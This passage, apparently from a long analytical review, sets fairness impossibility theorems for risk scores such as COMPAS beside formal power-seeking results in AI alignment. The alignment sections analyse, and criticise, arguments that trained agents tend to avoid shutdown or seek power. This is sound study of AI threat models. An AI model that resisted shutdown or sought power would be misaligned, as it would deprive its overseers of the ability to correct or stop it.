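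The study covered four problems. In Johnson County, Kansas, officials wanted to offer mental health outreach to 500 people at risk of being jailed. In San Jose, California, inspectors could not visit all 4,500 apartment buildings and similar properties each year and wanted to find the unsafe ones. In El Salvador, the education ministry wanted to identify students likely to drop out, and the study looked for the 10,000 at highest risk. The fourth problem was based on public data from the school fundraising site DonorsChoose and involved a hypothetical service that could help 1,000 requests at risk of going unfunded.

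These models made predictions, unlike the optimisation program of Bell and colleagues. Rodolfa and colleagues trained them on past data, used a later period to set a separate cut-off for each group that made recall equal, and tested the result on a still later period. Before the adjustment, recall in the jail problem was about 50 per cent higher for white people than for others, and the disparity among the Salvadoran students was as large as 250 per cent. The adjustment greatly reduced the disparities and changed overall precision (another name for the PPV) by no more than one percentage point in any of the four problems. The results were less steady for Hispanic people in the jail data, who made up only about 11 per cent of each cohort.

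The result from Rodolfa and colleagues is good evidence against the common belief that fairness always greatly reduces accuracy. It has less bearing on the impossibility theorems, which allow a designer to satisfy any one test. Rodolfa and colleagues equalised recall across groups but measured precision for everyone together, so they did not also try to equalise PPV or FPR.

### Calibrated scores with equal error rates

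Applying the tests to different things also loosens the conflict. In *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, Reich and Vijaykumar (2021) require calibration of the *score* and equal error rates in the *decision* made by applying a cut-off to it. They prove that a set of decisions can come from a calibrated score with a given cut-off if, in each group, the outcome rate is at least the cut-off among people above it and less than the cut-off among people below it. The PPVs therefore only need to reach the cut-off in each group, and they can be unequal.

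In the Broward County counts, for example, giving Black defendants the white defendants' error rates, as before, raises their PPV to about 70 per cent, compared with 59 per cent for white defendants. Among those labelled low-risk, 40 per cent of Black defendants and 29 per cent of white defendants would reoffend. Suppose each person's score is the figure for their race and label. These scores are calibrated, because each one equals the reoffending rate of the people who have it. A judge who detains everyone with a score above 54 per cent, the cut-off Reich and Vijaykumar use for COMPAS, never has to consider race, and the error rates are equal for the two groups.

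Reich and Vijaykumar use a subtler method that keeps many levels of score and looks for the most accurate version. On the real COMPAS scores, it removed the gap in error rates and preserved calibration. Both impossibility theorems still hold for the result. In the simple version above, the PPVs differ by 11 points, as Chouldechova's identity requires. Among people who do not reoffend, the average score is 47 per cent for Black people and 36 per cent for white people, so the scores fail one of Kleinberg and colleagues' balance conditions.

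The method has other drawbacks. The judge can ignore race only because whoever computes the scores has used it. The method is partly random, so two people with the same original score can get different new ones. It equalises error rates only for a cut-off known in advance, or for a narrow range of cut-offs if the scores are made less accurate.

In a simulated lending problem, Reich and Vijaykumar's method reduced accuracy only slightly. They used survey data with more than 1,800 features to predict who would be able to pay their rent, mortgage and utility bills. The most accurate model approved 80 per cent of creditworthy applicants with more education and 66 per cent of those with less. Their method approved 73 per cent of both groups and raised the lender's loss by about 3 per cent. Leaving out the sensitive features, a common alternative, raised the loss by 14 per cent and approved only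 60 per cent of creditworthy applicants with more education and 52 per cent of those with less.

### Where the conflict remains

Kleinberg and Raghavan also co-wrote a less hopeful paper, *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017). It kept calibration and relaxed the other conditions a long way, requiring only that one weighted sum of the two error rates be equal across groups. Because the paper studied scores rather than labels, it defined the false positive rate as the average score of people without the outcome, and the false negative rate as the average shortfall from 100 per cent among people with the outcome.

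If the tool cannot be made more accurate for the group it serves worse, meeting even this weak requirement means making it less accurate for the other group. Pleiss and colleagues do this by picking some members of the better-served group at random and replacing their scores with the group's base rate. This keeps the scores calibrated, and they prove that no other method achieves both calibration and equality with fewer errors. They doubt that people would accept it in medicine or criminal justice, where the tool would ignore information about people chosen at random. If a designer requires two different weighted sums of the error rates to be equal across groups, only perfect prediction can meet that requirement while keeping the scores calibrated.

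The idea was tested on three datasets. On data about heart disease, it did little harm, because the weighted errors of middle-aged and older people were already close. On income data, it equalised the false negative rates of men and women but widened the gap in false positive rates. On COMPAS, equalising the false positive rates was impossible.

Broward County's base rates help to explain the COMPAS result. The least informative calibrated score gives every white defendant their group's base rate, 39 per cent, so white defendants who do not reoffend cannot average more than that. But if the Black defendants who reoffend average 60 per cent, those who do not must average 42 per cent. Making the tool less informative about white defendants therefore cannot close the gap between the two groups' non-reoffenders, even if it gives every white defendant the same score.

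Reich and Vijaykumar succeeded with the same scores because they equalised the share of harmless people in each group who fell above the cut-off, and let the average scores differ.

The results of Pleiss and colleagues and Bell and colleagues are compatible for a similar reason. Pleiss and colleagues drop one of the error conditions but enforce the other exactly on a calibrated score. Bell and colleagues keep three conditions on a label and allow each a margin. Pleiss and colleagues also prove an approximate version of their theorem, as Kleinberg and colleagues did with Theorem 1.2, but in both versions conditions close to exact equality require prediction close to perfect. At a tolerance of 5 per cent, Theorem 1.2 no longer rules out anything in Broward County.

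A calibrated score needs a wider margin than a label. With Broward County's base rates, consider a score that gives reoffenders an average of about 60 per cent in both groups. If each of the two balance conditions may be off by 5 points, the score still fails, because the averages for people who do not reoffend remain 12 points apart. It passes only with a margin of about 9 points on both, compared with about 6 for the label discussed earlier. So the first small relaxation does not remove the conflict, and at COMPAS's level of accuracy, removing it takes margins that some courts might accept and others might not.

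### The Pokémon theorem

Allowing a small margin on each fairness test doesn't settle which tests to include. In *The Pokémon Theorem*, Matsui Smola and Smola prove that if two groups' data differ in any way, a model that passes every test on a finite checklist will fail some further test. Many such tests compare the average of some quantity in the two groups, such as the share of people who get a high-risk label. Two groups might have the same average income but a different spread, in which case comparing the averages would miss a gap in poverty rates. Unlike the older theorems, this one applies even when the base rates are equal.

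The remaining difference may still be small. On the COMPAS data, Matsui Smola and Smola found that the difference left after the best two tests was too small to measure. But those tests were mathematical combinations chosen to capture as much of the variation in the data as possible, so an auditor with an ordinary list of tests might miss more.

They also calculate how much unfairness a useful prediction requires when the goals are equal error rates and equal shares of people labelled. For a yes-or-no label, the result amounts to

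gap in shares labelled + larger gap in error rates ≥ base-rate gap × (1 − FNR − FPR)

The last factor measures how well the label separates people with the outcome from people without it. For white defendants in Broward County, it is 0.29. Multiplying it by the base-rate gap of 0.12 gives a minimum total of about 3.5 points. The actual label put 59 per cent of Black defendants and 35 per cent of white defendants in the higher-risk category, a gap of 24 points, and the larger gap in error rates was 21 points. These two gaps total 45 points, so this trade-off forces less than a tenth of the total.

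That comparison makes the case for relaxation look stronger than it is, because it leaves out the PPV, and keeping the PPVs close pushes the error rates apart. Chouldechova also thought that giving the label to an equal share of each group was a hard goal to justify in predicting crime. But the inequality is useful because it quantifies the conflict. Matsui Smola and Smola show that designers can reach the minimum, up to a certain level of accuracy, with a randomised cut-off for each group.

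### Relaxing the power-seeking theorem

The exact condition in the power-seeking theorem is an assumption about the agent, which must follow a perfectly optimal policy. A proof without this assumption covers more agents, so relaxing the condition has broadened the theorem in this case.

Turner and Tadepalli replaced optimality with *retargetability*, which is roughly how easily a change of goal changes behaviour. A decision procedure that favours a small set of outcomes under some goal is retargetable towards a larger set if shuffling the goal in a suitable way makes the procedure favour the larger set instead. They prove that any procedure with this property favours the larger set for most goals, in the same technical sense of "most" as in the 2021 paper. They also answer a question that paper left open, by showing that if n suitable shuffles lead to different goals, the procedure favours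 the larger set for at least n times as many goals as it favours the smaller one.

The earlier example with four end states shows why optimality isn't needed. Suppose an agent heads for the best end state but has a fault that makes it shut down 30 per cent of the time, whatever the rewards. In the 18 orders where shutdown is not the best state, it still stays on 70 per cent of the time. It is therefore more likely to stay on than shut down in the same 18 orders as a perfect agent. Even an agent that sought the *lowest* reward would stay on in 18 of the 24 orders. But if the fault occurs 60 per cent of the time, the agent is more likely to shut down than stay on in every order. Rearranging the rewards cannot change that, so the agent is not retargetable and the theorem does not apply.

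Turner and Tadepalli apply the idea to the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent that leaves the first room can reach far more outcomes than one that stays. They reason about what training would produce and do not measure trained agents. To apply the result to a real system, somebody would have to show that its training is retargetable in the required way. A training method that reliably made agents accept shutdown, whatever their other goals, would not be retargetable in that way. The result still relies on counting every shuffled goal equally.

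Krakovna and Kramár (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, deal with part of that last problem by taking training into account. They consider all the goals consistent with the rewards an agent received in training, and assume that the agent has learned one of them at random. They prove that, under some further assumptions, the agent will probably avoid shutdown in a new situation where it can either shut down or carry on.

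Training leaves the agent's goal open in situations it never covered. If no training episode came near any of the four end states, all 24 rankings of their rewards remain possible, and an agent that has learned one of them at random has a three-quarters chance of staying on. Assuming a random choice turns Turner's count of goals into a probability, a step deliberately left out of the 2021 paper.

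Krakovna and Kramár assume that the agent has learned a goal in the form of a reward function, that it cares a great deal about the distant future, and that it cannot get back from the new situation to any state it saw in training. They also assume that the goal is chosen at random from those consistent with training. This is the hardest assumption to defend, because training methods may heavily favour some consistent goals over others. The assumption that the agent cannot return to its training states matters just as much. If developers include shutdown in training and reward the agent for accepting it, the goals that remain consistent no longer treat shutdown and its alternatives alike, and the proof does not cover that agent.

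## The view that the formal model leaves out what matters

Some critics relax one condition and keep the rest of the formal model. Others object to the model as a whole because they think that fairness in a courtroom, or human control over an AI, depends mostly on things that a table of error rates or a diagram of states leaves out.

### The formalism trap

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known version of this objection. It argues that fairness is a property of social and legal systems, such as criminal justice, and that software used inside such a system cannot be fair by itself. It describes five "traps" for researchers who study the software in isolation. One of them, the *formalism trap*, is to treat a mathematical definition as a full account of a social idea such as fairness. Whether a decision is fair often depends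 on the setting and on how someone reached it, and people keep arguing about what fairness requires.

One of their examples comes from American employment law. Under a guideline of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, a hiring test is suspect if one group passes at less than 80 per cent of another group's rate. Computer scientists turned this guideline into a mathematical measure of bias. Suppose 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women pass a test. The women's pass rate is two-thirds of the men's, which is below the 80 per cent threshold. But in court this is only the first step. The employer can answer that the test is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The women can still win if they show that the employer refused to use an equally effective test that discriminates less. The same pass rates can therefore come from a lawful test or an unlawful one.

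Failing one of the tests in the COMPAS dispute could likewise be a reason to demand an explanation, which would make the impossibility theorems less alarming.

Selbst and colleagues also describe a *framing trap*, in which designers model only part of the system that has to be fair. For example, a tool might have a false positive rate of 30 per cent in each of two groups. If a judge jails everyone labelled higher-risk in one group but only half of those in the other, the false positive rates of the jailing decisions are 30 and 15 per cent. This is a bigger problem for promises of fairness than for the impossibility theorems, because a promise about the score may not hold for the judge's decisions, while Chouldechova's identity applies to both.

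### Green's two ways out

Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, criticises the theorems themselves in this way. Green accepts the mathematics but objects that researchers analyse a single decision, such as whether to jail a defendant before trial, and treat everything around it as fixed. The only reform they can then consider is a better way of making that decision, which makes the limits on how fair it can be seem like limits on justice in general.

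A perfectly accurate score would pass all the tests in the COMPAS dispute, because perfect prediction is one of the exceptions to the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues. With Broward County's base rates, it would also label 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants as future reoffenders. A judge who jailed everyone with that label would jail Black defendants at 1.3 times the rate of white defendants. Green attributes the difference in risk to past and present discrimination, so a score that passes all the tests would in effect punish Black communities for conditions that discrimination created. In *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, Fazelpour and Lipton (2020) make the related criticism that fairness metrics measure how far the world is from one in which groups are equal, but do not account for how the inequality arose or what responsibility each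 decision-maker has for it.

Green takes his solution from philosophers and legal scholars who have dealt with similar dilemmas about equality. In American college admissions, judging every applicant by one standard favours those who went to better schools, while giving some applicants special treatment leads to lawsuits. The dilemma is so hard because schools are unequal and so much in later life depends on getting into college. A government could change either without first settling the dispute about admissions.

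For bail, Green proposes two kinds of reform. The *relational response* tries to change the social relations behind the difference in risk. Wider access to education, welfare and affordable housing reduces crime, so it could also narrow the gap between Black and white defendants. Legislatures could repeal laws that were passed to control minorities by criminalising certain behaviour. The *structural response* tries to change what the decision does to people. Several jurisdictions have stopped seeking detention for people arrested for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, and have seen no increase in reoffending. Courts can also respond to high risk with support instead of jail, and some American programmes that do this have improved defendants' well-being and reduced reoffending. Green adds that detention prevents some crime while it lasts but makes people more likely to offend later, and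 one study found no net effect on crime.

If the relational response succeeded completely, base rates would be equal, which is the other exception to Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem. The structural response leaves the theorem in force but reduces the harm that errors do. Suppose a higher-risk label means 60 days in jail before trial, and the false positive rates are 45 and 28 per cent, as in the earlier example. By Chouldechova's calculation of penalties, people who would not have reoffended spend about 10 days longer in jail, on average, if they belong to the group with the higher base rate. If the label meant 6 days, the difference would be about one day.

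So only the relational response strictly escapes the impossibility, and it is much slower than the other. This is consistent with Green's wording, which is that without the surrounding injustices the impossibility would not arise, "or, at least, would not be so concerning".

### What a court still has to decide

A judge who has to release or detain someone tonight cannot wait for better schools to reduce crime. If the court uses a risk score, somebody chose which fairness test it would fail.

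*What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, a 2024 survey in Communications of the ACM, takes up this problem. Its author, Manish Raghavan, proved one of the theorems with Kleinberg and Mullainathan. He agrees with Green that a theorem about predictions is no reason to accept that courts must decide by prediction. But as long as courts do decide that way, the theorem applies, and a decision-maker has to decide what fairness means.

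Refusing to use a score is therefore not enough, because the judge then estimates the risk personally, and the theorem covers human estimates too. Letting a tool hand some cases over to a judge does not help either. In theory, the tool can satisfy every condition on the cases it keeps if the two groups have equal base rates among those cases, but the whole process, including the judge's cases, still cannot satisfy every condition.

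Programmes that offer support face the same limit. A city that wants to offer housing to high-risk defendants has to predict who they are, and if base rates differ between groups, its predictions will be miscalibrated or have unequal error rates. Raghavan suggests that people may find this more acceptable when the purpose is to help. That is plausible for false positives, where someone gets a flat they did not need, but less so for false negatives, where someone who needed help goes without it.

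Courts could also stop basing detention on predicted risk. The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt argues that punishment should depend only on what people have done. This fits sentencing better than bail, because a court has not yet established what a defendant awaiting trial has done. Applied strictly to bail, it would mean releasing almost everyone. Releasing everyone would make the false positive rate zero in both groups. A rule that detained people according to the charge would probably still have unequal error rates. But a court that does not claim to predict anything has less reason to care about one side of the conflict, whether detention is equally predictive for both groups.

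The theorem is useful here because it narrows the court's options. A court can keep a calibrated score and defend the gap in error rates, equalise the error rates and accept that a label means different things for different groups, or stop detaining people for their predicted risk. No score would let it avoid this choice. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016), another early proof that some notions of fairness are incompatible, also presents the main benefit of such results as forcing people to state the values behind their assumptions. Selbst and colleagues might not object, since they write that researchers can avoid the formalism trap without giving up mathematical definitions, provided they ask whose problem each definition solves.

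Green would reply that a list of choices is misleading if it includes only ways of running the existing system. This is a fair criticism of work that considers only releasing or detaining people, but less so of the theorem, which takes base rates as an input and so also shows what would have to change for the conflict to disappear. Someone would also have to carry out Green's wider approach. Raghavan notes that a government can debate structural reform democratically, while a private company may have neither the expertise nor the incentive to do so.

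### What "power" means in the theorem

Thorstad makes a similar complaint about the power-seeking theorem, though without discussing fairness. People cite the theorem to support the argument that AI could cause a permanent catastrophe by seeking power. That argument depends on the strong claim that agents with a wide range of goals would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity. Thorstad argues that Turner and colleagues prove something else. In their model, power is an agent's average ability to reach its goals and involves no control over people.

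In the example with four end states, the hub has a power of 3.75 because the agent can choose the best of A, B and C from there. The calculation does not depend on what happens to people in A, B or C, so the hub would have the same power if A were a cure for malaria and B and C were equally welcome. Thorstad writes that the theorem is just as compatible with an agent that wants to be in the best position to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales.

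Valuing power also does not mean seeking it by any means. Thorstad would find more money useful but would not rob a bank, even with no chance of being caught. Anyone who expects AI systems to seek power that way would have to show that the systems lack such scruples or hold them too weakly.

The theorem's result about shutdown is closer to the claim the argument depends on, but Thorstad thinks it belongs later in the argument. It answers the objection that people could switch a dangerous AI off, which only comes up once there is reason to think the AI is dangerous. Thorstad calls this substitution of one claim for another "premise shifting".

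This criticism succeeds against anyone who cites the theorem as proof that AI will try to take over. It matters less for the more modest concern that an agent might avoid being shut down. Developers rely on being able to switch a system off because they expect to make mistakes they have not foreseen. An agent that avoids shutdown deprives them of that safeguard, even if it has no interest in ruling anyone and its goal is only slightly wrong. "Power" in the theorem's sense is relevant to this concern even though it does not mean control over people, as readers could easily assume.

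### Dreamland

Thorstad's other argument concerns the model's representation of shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave. Thorstad replaces this state with a large network of states called Dreamland. An agent that enters can move freely among these states but never get out, and each state corresponds to something harmless inside the machine, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough to contain a relabelled copy of the futures outside it, the theorem implies that, for most reward functions, entering Dreamland is at least as good as staying out.

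In the four-state example, suppose that nine Dreamland states replace shutdown and that the agent can settle in any of them. The agent now ranks twelve possible final states, these nine plus A, B and C. Shutdown ranked first in a quarter of the possible orders, but a Dreamland state ranks first in three-quarters, even though from a human point of view the agent is equally out of the way in both cases.

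This leaves Turner and colleagues with a dilemma. They can accept the result, but then the danger has an easy solution. Developers could build a Dreamland, teach their agents about it and expect most of them to go there and stay. Alternatively, they can say that a sophisticated agent would see that the dream states are much alike and value them alike. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this answer, but argues that it abandons the argument from counting states. If an agent would treat Dreamland much as it treats shutdown, its behaviour does not depend on whether the modeller drew one state or nine. Drawing shutdown as a single state is then no evidence that the agent will avoid it.

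The best defence of the theorem is to agree that the agent would value the dream states alike, and then to count only outcomes that a goal might treat differently. If all nine dream states must have the same reward, then, as before, there are four different rewards to assign, and staying out is best in 18 of their 24 possible orders. There is good reason to group the states this way, because many goals concern the world outside the machine, which is the same whichever sheep the agent is counting.

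This also explains why Dreamland would not be an easy solution in practice. Dreamland would be a program on a real computer, and an agent that stayed outside could often run the same program. The agent would then have every option that Dreamland offers, as well as others.

This defence makes the theorem less attractive, because it relies on a claim about which outcomes goals treat alike. Part of the theorem's appeal was that it seemed to need no such claim. Thorstad could also reply, by the same reasoning, that an agent with decent training might regard every way of harming people as equally unacceptable, so the number of ways would not matter. This is close to Thorstad's further objection that we learn little about how an agent will behave by shuffling its rewards.

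Changing the description is therefore a more serious problem in the alignment case than in the fairness case. Chouldechova's identity holds for whatever table results from a court's description of its decisions. The power-seeking theorem also remains true under any description, but its implication for shutdown can reverse when a modeller represents the same off switch differently.

### Abstraction traps in alignment research

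In *AI Development for the Public Interest*, Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021) apply Selbst and colleagues' traps to AI safety as a field, along with fair machine learning and research on machines that work alongside people. They think all three fields are at risk of the formalism trap. For example, people may regard a system as reliable more because it is predictable than because it has been formally proved safe. They add that rigorous work in AI safety often assumes perfectly rational agents and starts from a fixed objective.

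Andrus and colleagues compare fields rather than examine particular theorems, but the framing trap applies easily to the power-seeking theorem. Its model treats people as part of the fixed rule that determines the next state. They can respond to a problem by redesigning the agent, passing a law or cutting off the electricity supply only in ways the rule already includes. This omission could make the danger look larger or smaller than it is, since people might intervene to stop the agent or race to deploy it.

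The sociotechnical criticism has also reached policy debates. In *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in Science, Lazar and Nelson (2023) argued that the prevailing technical agenda was inadequate, and that only an approach that considers AI together with the society around it could limit the dangers. Nelson had been acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. In November 2023, Lazar helped organise a workshop at Stanford that, according to Stanford HAI (2024), brought AI safety researchers together with people who work on fairness and accountability.

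Some writers treat fairness and alignment as one subject. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) defines an AI as misaligned whenever it acts on a reward function that differs from people's true welfare, and so classes bias in machine learning as an alignment problem. On this view, the formalism trap resembles the familiar worry in alignment that a system will optimise a measure that leaves out part of what people want.

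Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, develops the criticism furthest. Großmann cites Selbst and colleagues, who argue that nobody can understand a technical component apart from the society around it, and concludes that aligning each AI system would not make society safe. In predictive policing, for example, sending more police to a district means that they observe more crime there, and a model trained on those observations sends still more police. This can happen even if the police record crime accurately wherever they go. Großmann also cites a study of AI models trained to follow Anthropic's ethical principles. Groups of these models achieved business goals more effectively than single models, but their solutions followed the principles less well. As Großmann acknowledges, such studies do not establish that each model was perfectly aligned, so they support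 the claim without proving it.

Großmann's disagreement with Dai and Xiao's *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) closely resembles the one between Green and Raghavan. Dai and Xiao start from the two fairness theorems, cite research that found many models with only small disparities, and conclude that inconsistent goals need not prevent people from building responsible AI. Großmann agrees that useful systems are possible, but replies that someone still has to keep choosing between the goals.

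*The Specification Trap* (2025) makes the argument closest to Green's. It attributes the difficulty in Yao's claim that verifying an AI's safety is intractable to the use of a fixed specification, not to the aim of alignment, which suggests that alignment might be achievable if the specification could change. But Green's relational response relies on an exception written into the fairness theorem, and Yao's verification result has no exception for specifications that change. Checking a system against its current specification can be just as hard as checking it against a fixed one.

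## What plays the part of base rates in an alignment theorem

The fairness theorems apply only where two groups' base rates differ, and interpretations of the theorems first diverge over how to understand that difference. Someone who sees a limit that no design can escape treats the difference as a fact about the defendants, while Green treats it as a result of discrimination that policy could undo. Both need to know how large it is. The base rates for COMPAS come from public records, and people still dispute them. The corresponding quantity in the power-seeking theorem is how likely training is to give an agent each possible goal, and nobody has measured it.

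### Arrests are not offences

ProPublica's data error concerned which arrests to count. A more basic problem is that the records show arrests, not offences. Chouldechova calls this a key limitation of her analysis. She cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes, so some people in her data who appear not to have reoffended probably did. She warns that tests of fairness on these data may be misleading if police catch offenders in one group more often than in the other.

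Her two percentages are shares of crimes, while a base rate is a share of people. Someone who offends repeatedly has several chances of being arrested. If each violent crime has an independent 46 per cent chance of leading to an arrest, someone who commits three has an 84 per cent chance of being arrested at least once. For someone who commits five property crimes, at 19.4 per cent each, the chance is 66 per cent. The number of reoffenders missing from the records therefore depends on how often people offend as well as on how the police work.

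Suppose 60 per cent of each group reoffend within two years, and the police catch 85 per cent of the reoffenders in the first group and 65 per cent in the second. The recorded rates are 0.60 × 0.85 = 51 per cent and 0.60 × 0.65 = 39 per cent, the same as those for Black and white defendants in Broward County. But the true base rates are equal, and equal base rates are one of the exceptions to the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues. The tests would still conflict for a score that predicts arrests, but need not for one that predicts offences.

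In this hypothetical case, a label can also pass a test based on recorded reoffending but fail it badly when the test uses actual reoffending. The earlier example had a PPV of 60 per cent and an FNR of 35 per cent in both groups. If the label picks out reoffenders equally often whether or not the police catch them, the figures change as follows.

| | First group, by arrests | First group, by offences | Second group, by arrests | Second group, by offences |
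|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 60% | 39% | 60% |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 71% | 60% | 92% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 41% | 28% | 8% |
| False negative rate | 35% | 35% | 35% | 35% |

With 2,000 people in each group, 420 reoffenders in the second group escape arrest, and 273 of them have the higher-risk label. These 273 labels are correct but count as mistakes in the records. Without them, 65 wrong higher-risk labels are left among the 800 people who did not reoffend. In the first group, 117 apparent mistakes are correct, and 325 wrong labels are left. With these corrections, the gap in false positive rates nearly doubles, and the PPVs that Northpointe relied on are no longer equal, because they were equal only in the records.

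The same records could also be wrong in the opposite direction. If the police catch 60 per cent of reoffenders in the first group and 65 per cent in the second, recorded rates of 51 and 39 per cent mean true rates of 85 and 60 per cent. The true gap is then 25 points, compared with a recorded gap of 12.

### Which way the records err

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, think the records exaggerate the gap. They point out that there are reliable data on who gets arrested but not on who commits crimes, and they know of no evidence that Black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate than others. They cite a survey estimate that Black people make up 12.5 per cent of illegal drug users, whereas Black people account for 29 per cent of drug arrests. They conclude that a fairness adjustment can make a tool worse at predicting arrests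 without making it worse at predicting crime.

That is possible, as the hypothetical case illustrates, but their own analysis doesn't establish how far arrests and offences diverge. They estimate a racial bias of 12 to 19 per cent in the COMPAS data. They describe this in one place as a gap in risk scores between otherwise similar people, and in another as a gap in recidivism rates. Either way, they calculated it from data that include only offences that led to an arrest.

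The evidence on violent crime points partly the other way. In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) examined about 3.5 million violent incidents in 16 American states, each with one offender and one victim. The police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates for murder and rape, but generally arrested white offenders more often for robbery and assault. Much of this difference arose because arrest rates were lower in places where more of the offenders were Black. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the police may put less effort into less serious violent crimes when the victims are Black, or that residents with a long experience of discrimination may cooperate less with the police.

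If this pattern held in Broward County, arrests for violence would understate the gap. But Fogliato and colleagues also found that the direction of the disparity changed with the set of crimes they analysed. Their data also include only crimes that the police know about. COMPAS predicts new offences of almost any kind, from misdemeanours to serious violence, so its base rates could contain errors in both directions.

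Mayson (2019) argues in *Bias In, Bias Out* that the right response depends on which of these explanations is true. If uneven policing has distorted the records, someone should correct them, and if that is impossible, courts should not base risk assessments on them. If the groups really offend at different rates, no change to the data or the formula can remove the disparity. Mayson complains that some people in the debate assume the first explanation and others the second, often without saying so.

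Treating a real difference as a distortion can do harm. Mayson describes a study in which the statistician Richard Berk adjusted juvenile justice data so that a tool predicted violence equally often for Black and white teenagers. The tool missed 92 per cent of the white teenagers and 98 per cent of the Black teenagers whom the police later arrested for violence. Most violent crime is between people of the same race, and Black teenagers had the higher arrest rate. To the extent that the arrests reflected real violence, the extra errors would have harmed mainly Black victims.

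Mayson's more general argument is that prediction projects past patterns into the future, and it holds under either explanation. Where one group has more arrests on record, any method that learns from the record will predict more arrests for that group. This includes a judge who relies on experience, though a judge's reasoning is harder to inspect than a formula. A designer can exchange one disparity for another, as the fairness theorems imply, but the inequality in the record will still produce a disparity by some measure.

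### The weight on each goal

Chouldechova's identity has a place for the base rate, p, and anyone who uses the identity has to put a number there. The power-seeking theorem has no such place. It counts the ways of assigning rewards to states, without any claim about how often real agents have each one. To predict what an agent will do, somebody has to add those frequencies, or weights:

chance of shutdown = total weight of the reward assignments that make shutdown best

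In the example with four end states, shutdown is best in 6 of the 24 possible orders. If every order is equally likely, the agent shuts down 25 per cent of the time. Suppose instead that training produces one of those six orders 90 per cent of the time, so that each of the six has a weight of about 15 per cent and each of the other 18 about half a per cent. The agent then shuts down 90 per cent of the time, although the count is still 6 in 24 and the theorem still holds. Treating the count as a forecast makes the same mistake as giving every defendant a 50 per cent risk of reoffending because there are two possible outcomes.

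The count is still useful because it determines how strongly training has to favour shutdown. With three end states beyond the hub, an agent is more likely than not to shut down only if each order that favours shutdown is, on average, more than three times as likely as each order that doesn't. With 99 end states, that factor has to be more than 99. How hard that is to achieve depends on how training works, which the model does not include.

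Thorstad thinks it is not a lot to ask that an agent accept shutdown, even if most shuffled versions of its values would favour staying on. An agent acts on the values it has, so what it would do under shuffled values is, in Thorstad's phrase, "motivationally inert". The most natural way to rescue the argument is to say that an agent which accepts shutdown is lucky, because slightly different training might easily have given it one of the shuffled sets of values, most of which favour staying on.

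Thorstad answers with a choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. Someone might value helping at 1 and robbing at −100. Swapping the numbers describes a person who likes robbery and hates helping, but a decent person did not come close to having those values. Adding blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 gives four outcomes, which can be ranked in 24 orders, and 18 of those rank a crime first. The proportions match those in the example with four end states, but nobody would conclude from them that a passer-by has a 75 per cent chance of committing a crime. Thorstad expects a superintelligent agent, even with imperfect training, to learn reliably that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity.

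The example does refute the idea that counting alone gives a probability. But it is persuasive partly because everyone has met thousands of people and knows roughly how they turn out. We have no comparable experience of superintelligent agents. Training can also go wrong without permuting the agent's values. If shutdown is worth 4 to an agent and A is worth 3, an error that adds 1.5 to the value of A is enough to make the agent stay on. Thorstad mentions a real agent that learned to open chests with keys and then, in places with plenty of keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. Its goal was wrong, but close to the intended one and far from a random permutation of it. We need to know how likely errors like these are, and we can't learn that by giving every permutation equal weight.

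### Goals drawn at random

Two philosophers have examined what follows if an agent's goals are random. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and gives every possible course of events a random number for how much Sia wants it. The numbers are independent and all have the same average. In any single choice between two options, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. With more options or a series of choices, however, Gallow finds three biases.

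Sia tends to prefer options that leave less to chance. The value of a gamble is an average over many outcomes, so it is usually middling, while a certain outcome is more often very good or very bad. The best of several options is therefore more likely to be a certain one. Sia also tends to keep its present desires. If changing them would lead it to pick A over B, it compares one future, in which it has new desires and A, with the better of two futures in which it keeps its old desires. If the values of all three futures come from the same distribution, keeping the old desires is the better choice two times out of three.

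The remaining bias, towards having more choices later, comes closest to the power-seeking theorem. Suppose Sia sees ten prizes, one a day, and the game ends when it takes one. The first prize has a 10 per cent chance of being the best, so Sia has a 90 per cent chance of waiting on the first day. But this bias can also favour a dangerous option. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game or play a round of Russian roulette. If it survives the round, it faces the same choice again. Random desires make Sia more likely to play, because playing can lead to more choices.

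Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or self-improvement, the other items on Bostrom's list. Even the three biases only make an act more likely than some alternatives, and the act may still be unlikely. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't pick either. Gallow concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis has "grains of truth" but gives at best weak support to the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome.

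Tarsney makes weaker assumptions about randomness, mainly that swapping the values of any two outcomes does not change how probable a set of goals is. Power, for Tarsney, is the range of outcomes, or of gambles over outcomes, that an agent can bring about. If one situation offers everything that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it, because it can never do worse there and may do better. Such an agent may even give something up or take a risk to get there. Tarsney sees this as the element of truth in the claim that agents seek power.

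Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so the result may not apply to them. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict the choices of every kind of random agent. Suppose there are four outcomes. In one situation, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. In the other, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to a half, leaving the others at a sixth each.

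An agent that likes three of the outcomes and hates the fourth prefers the first situation, where it is certain to get an outcome it likes, to the second, where its chance is five in six. An agent that likes just one outcome prefers the second situation, where its chance of getting that outcome is a half instead of a third. Either agent's goals could have been drawn at random, with no outcome favoured in advance. Predicting the choice therefore requires knowing whether most agents are easy or hard to please, which is again a fact about weights.

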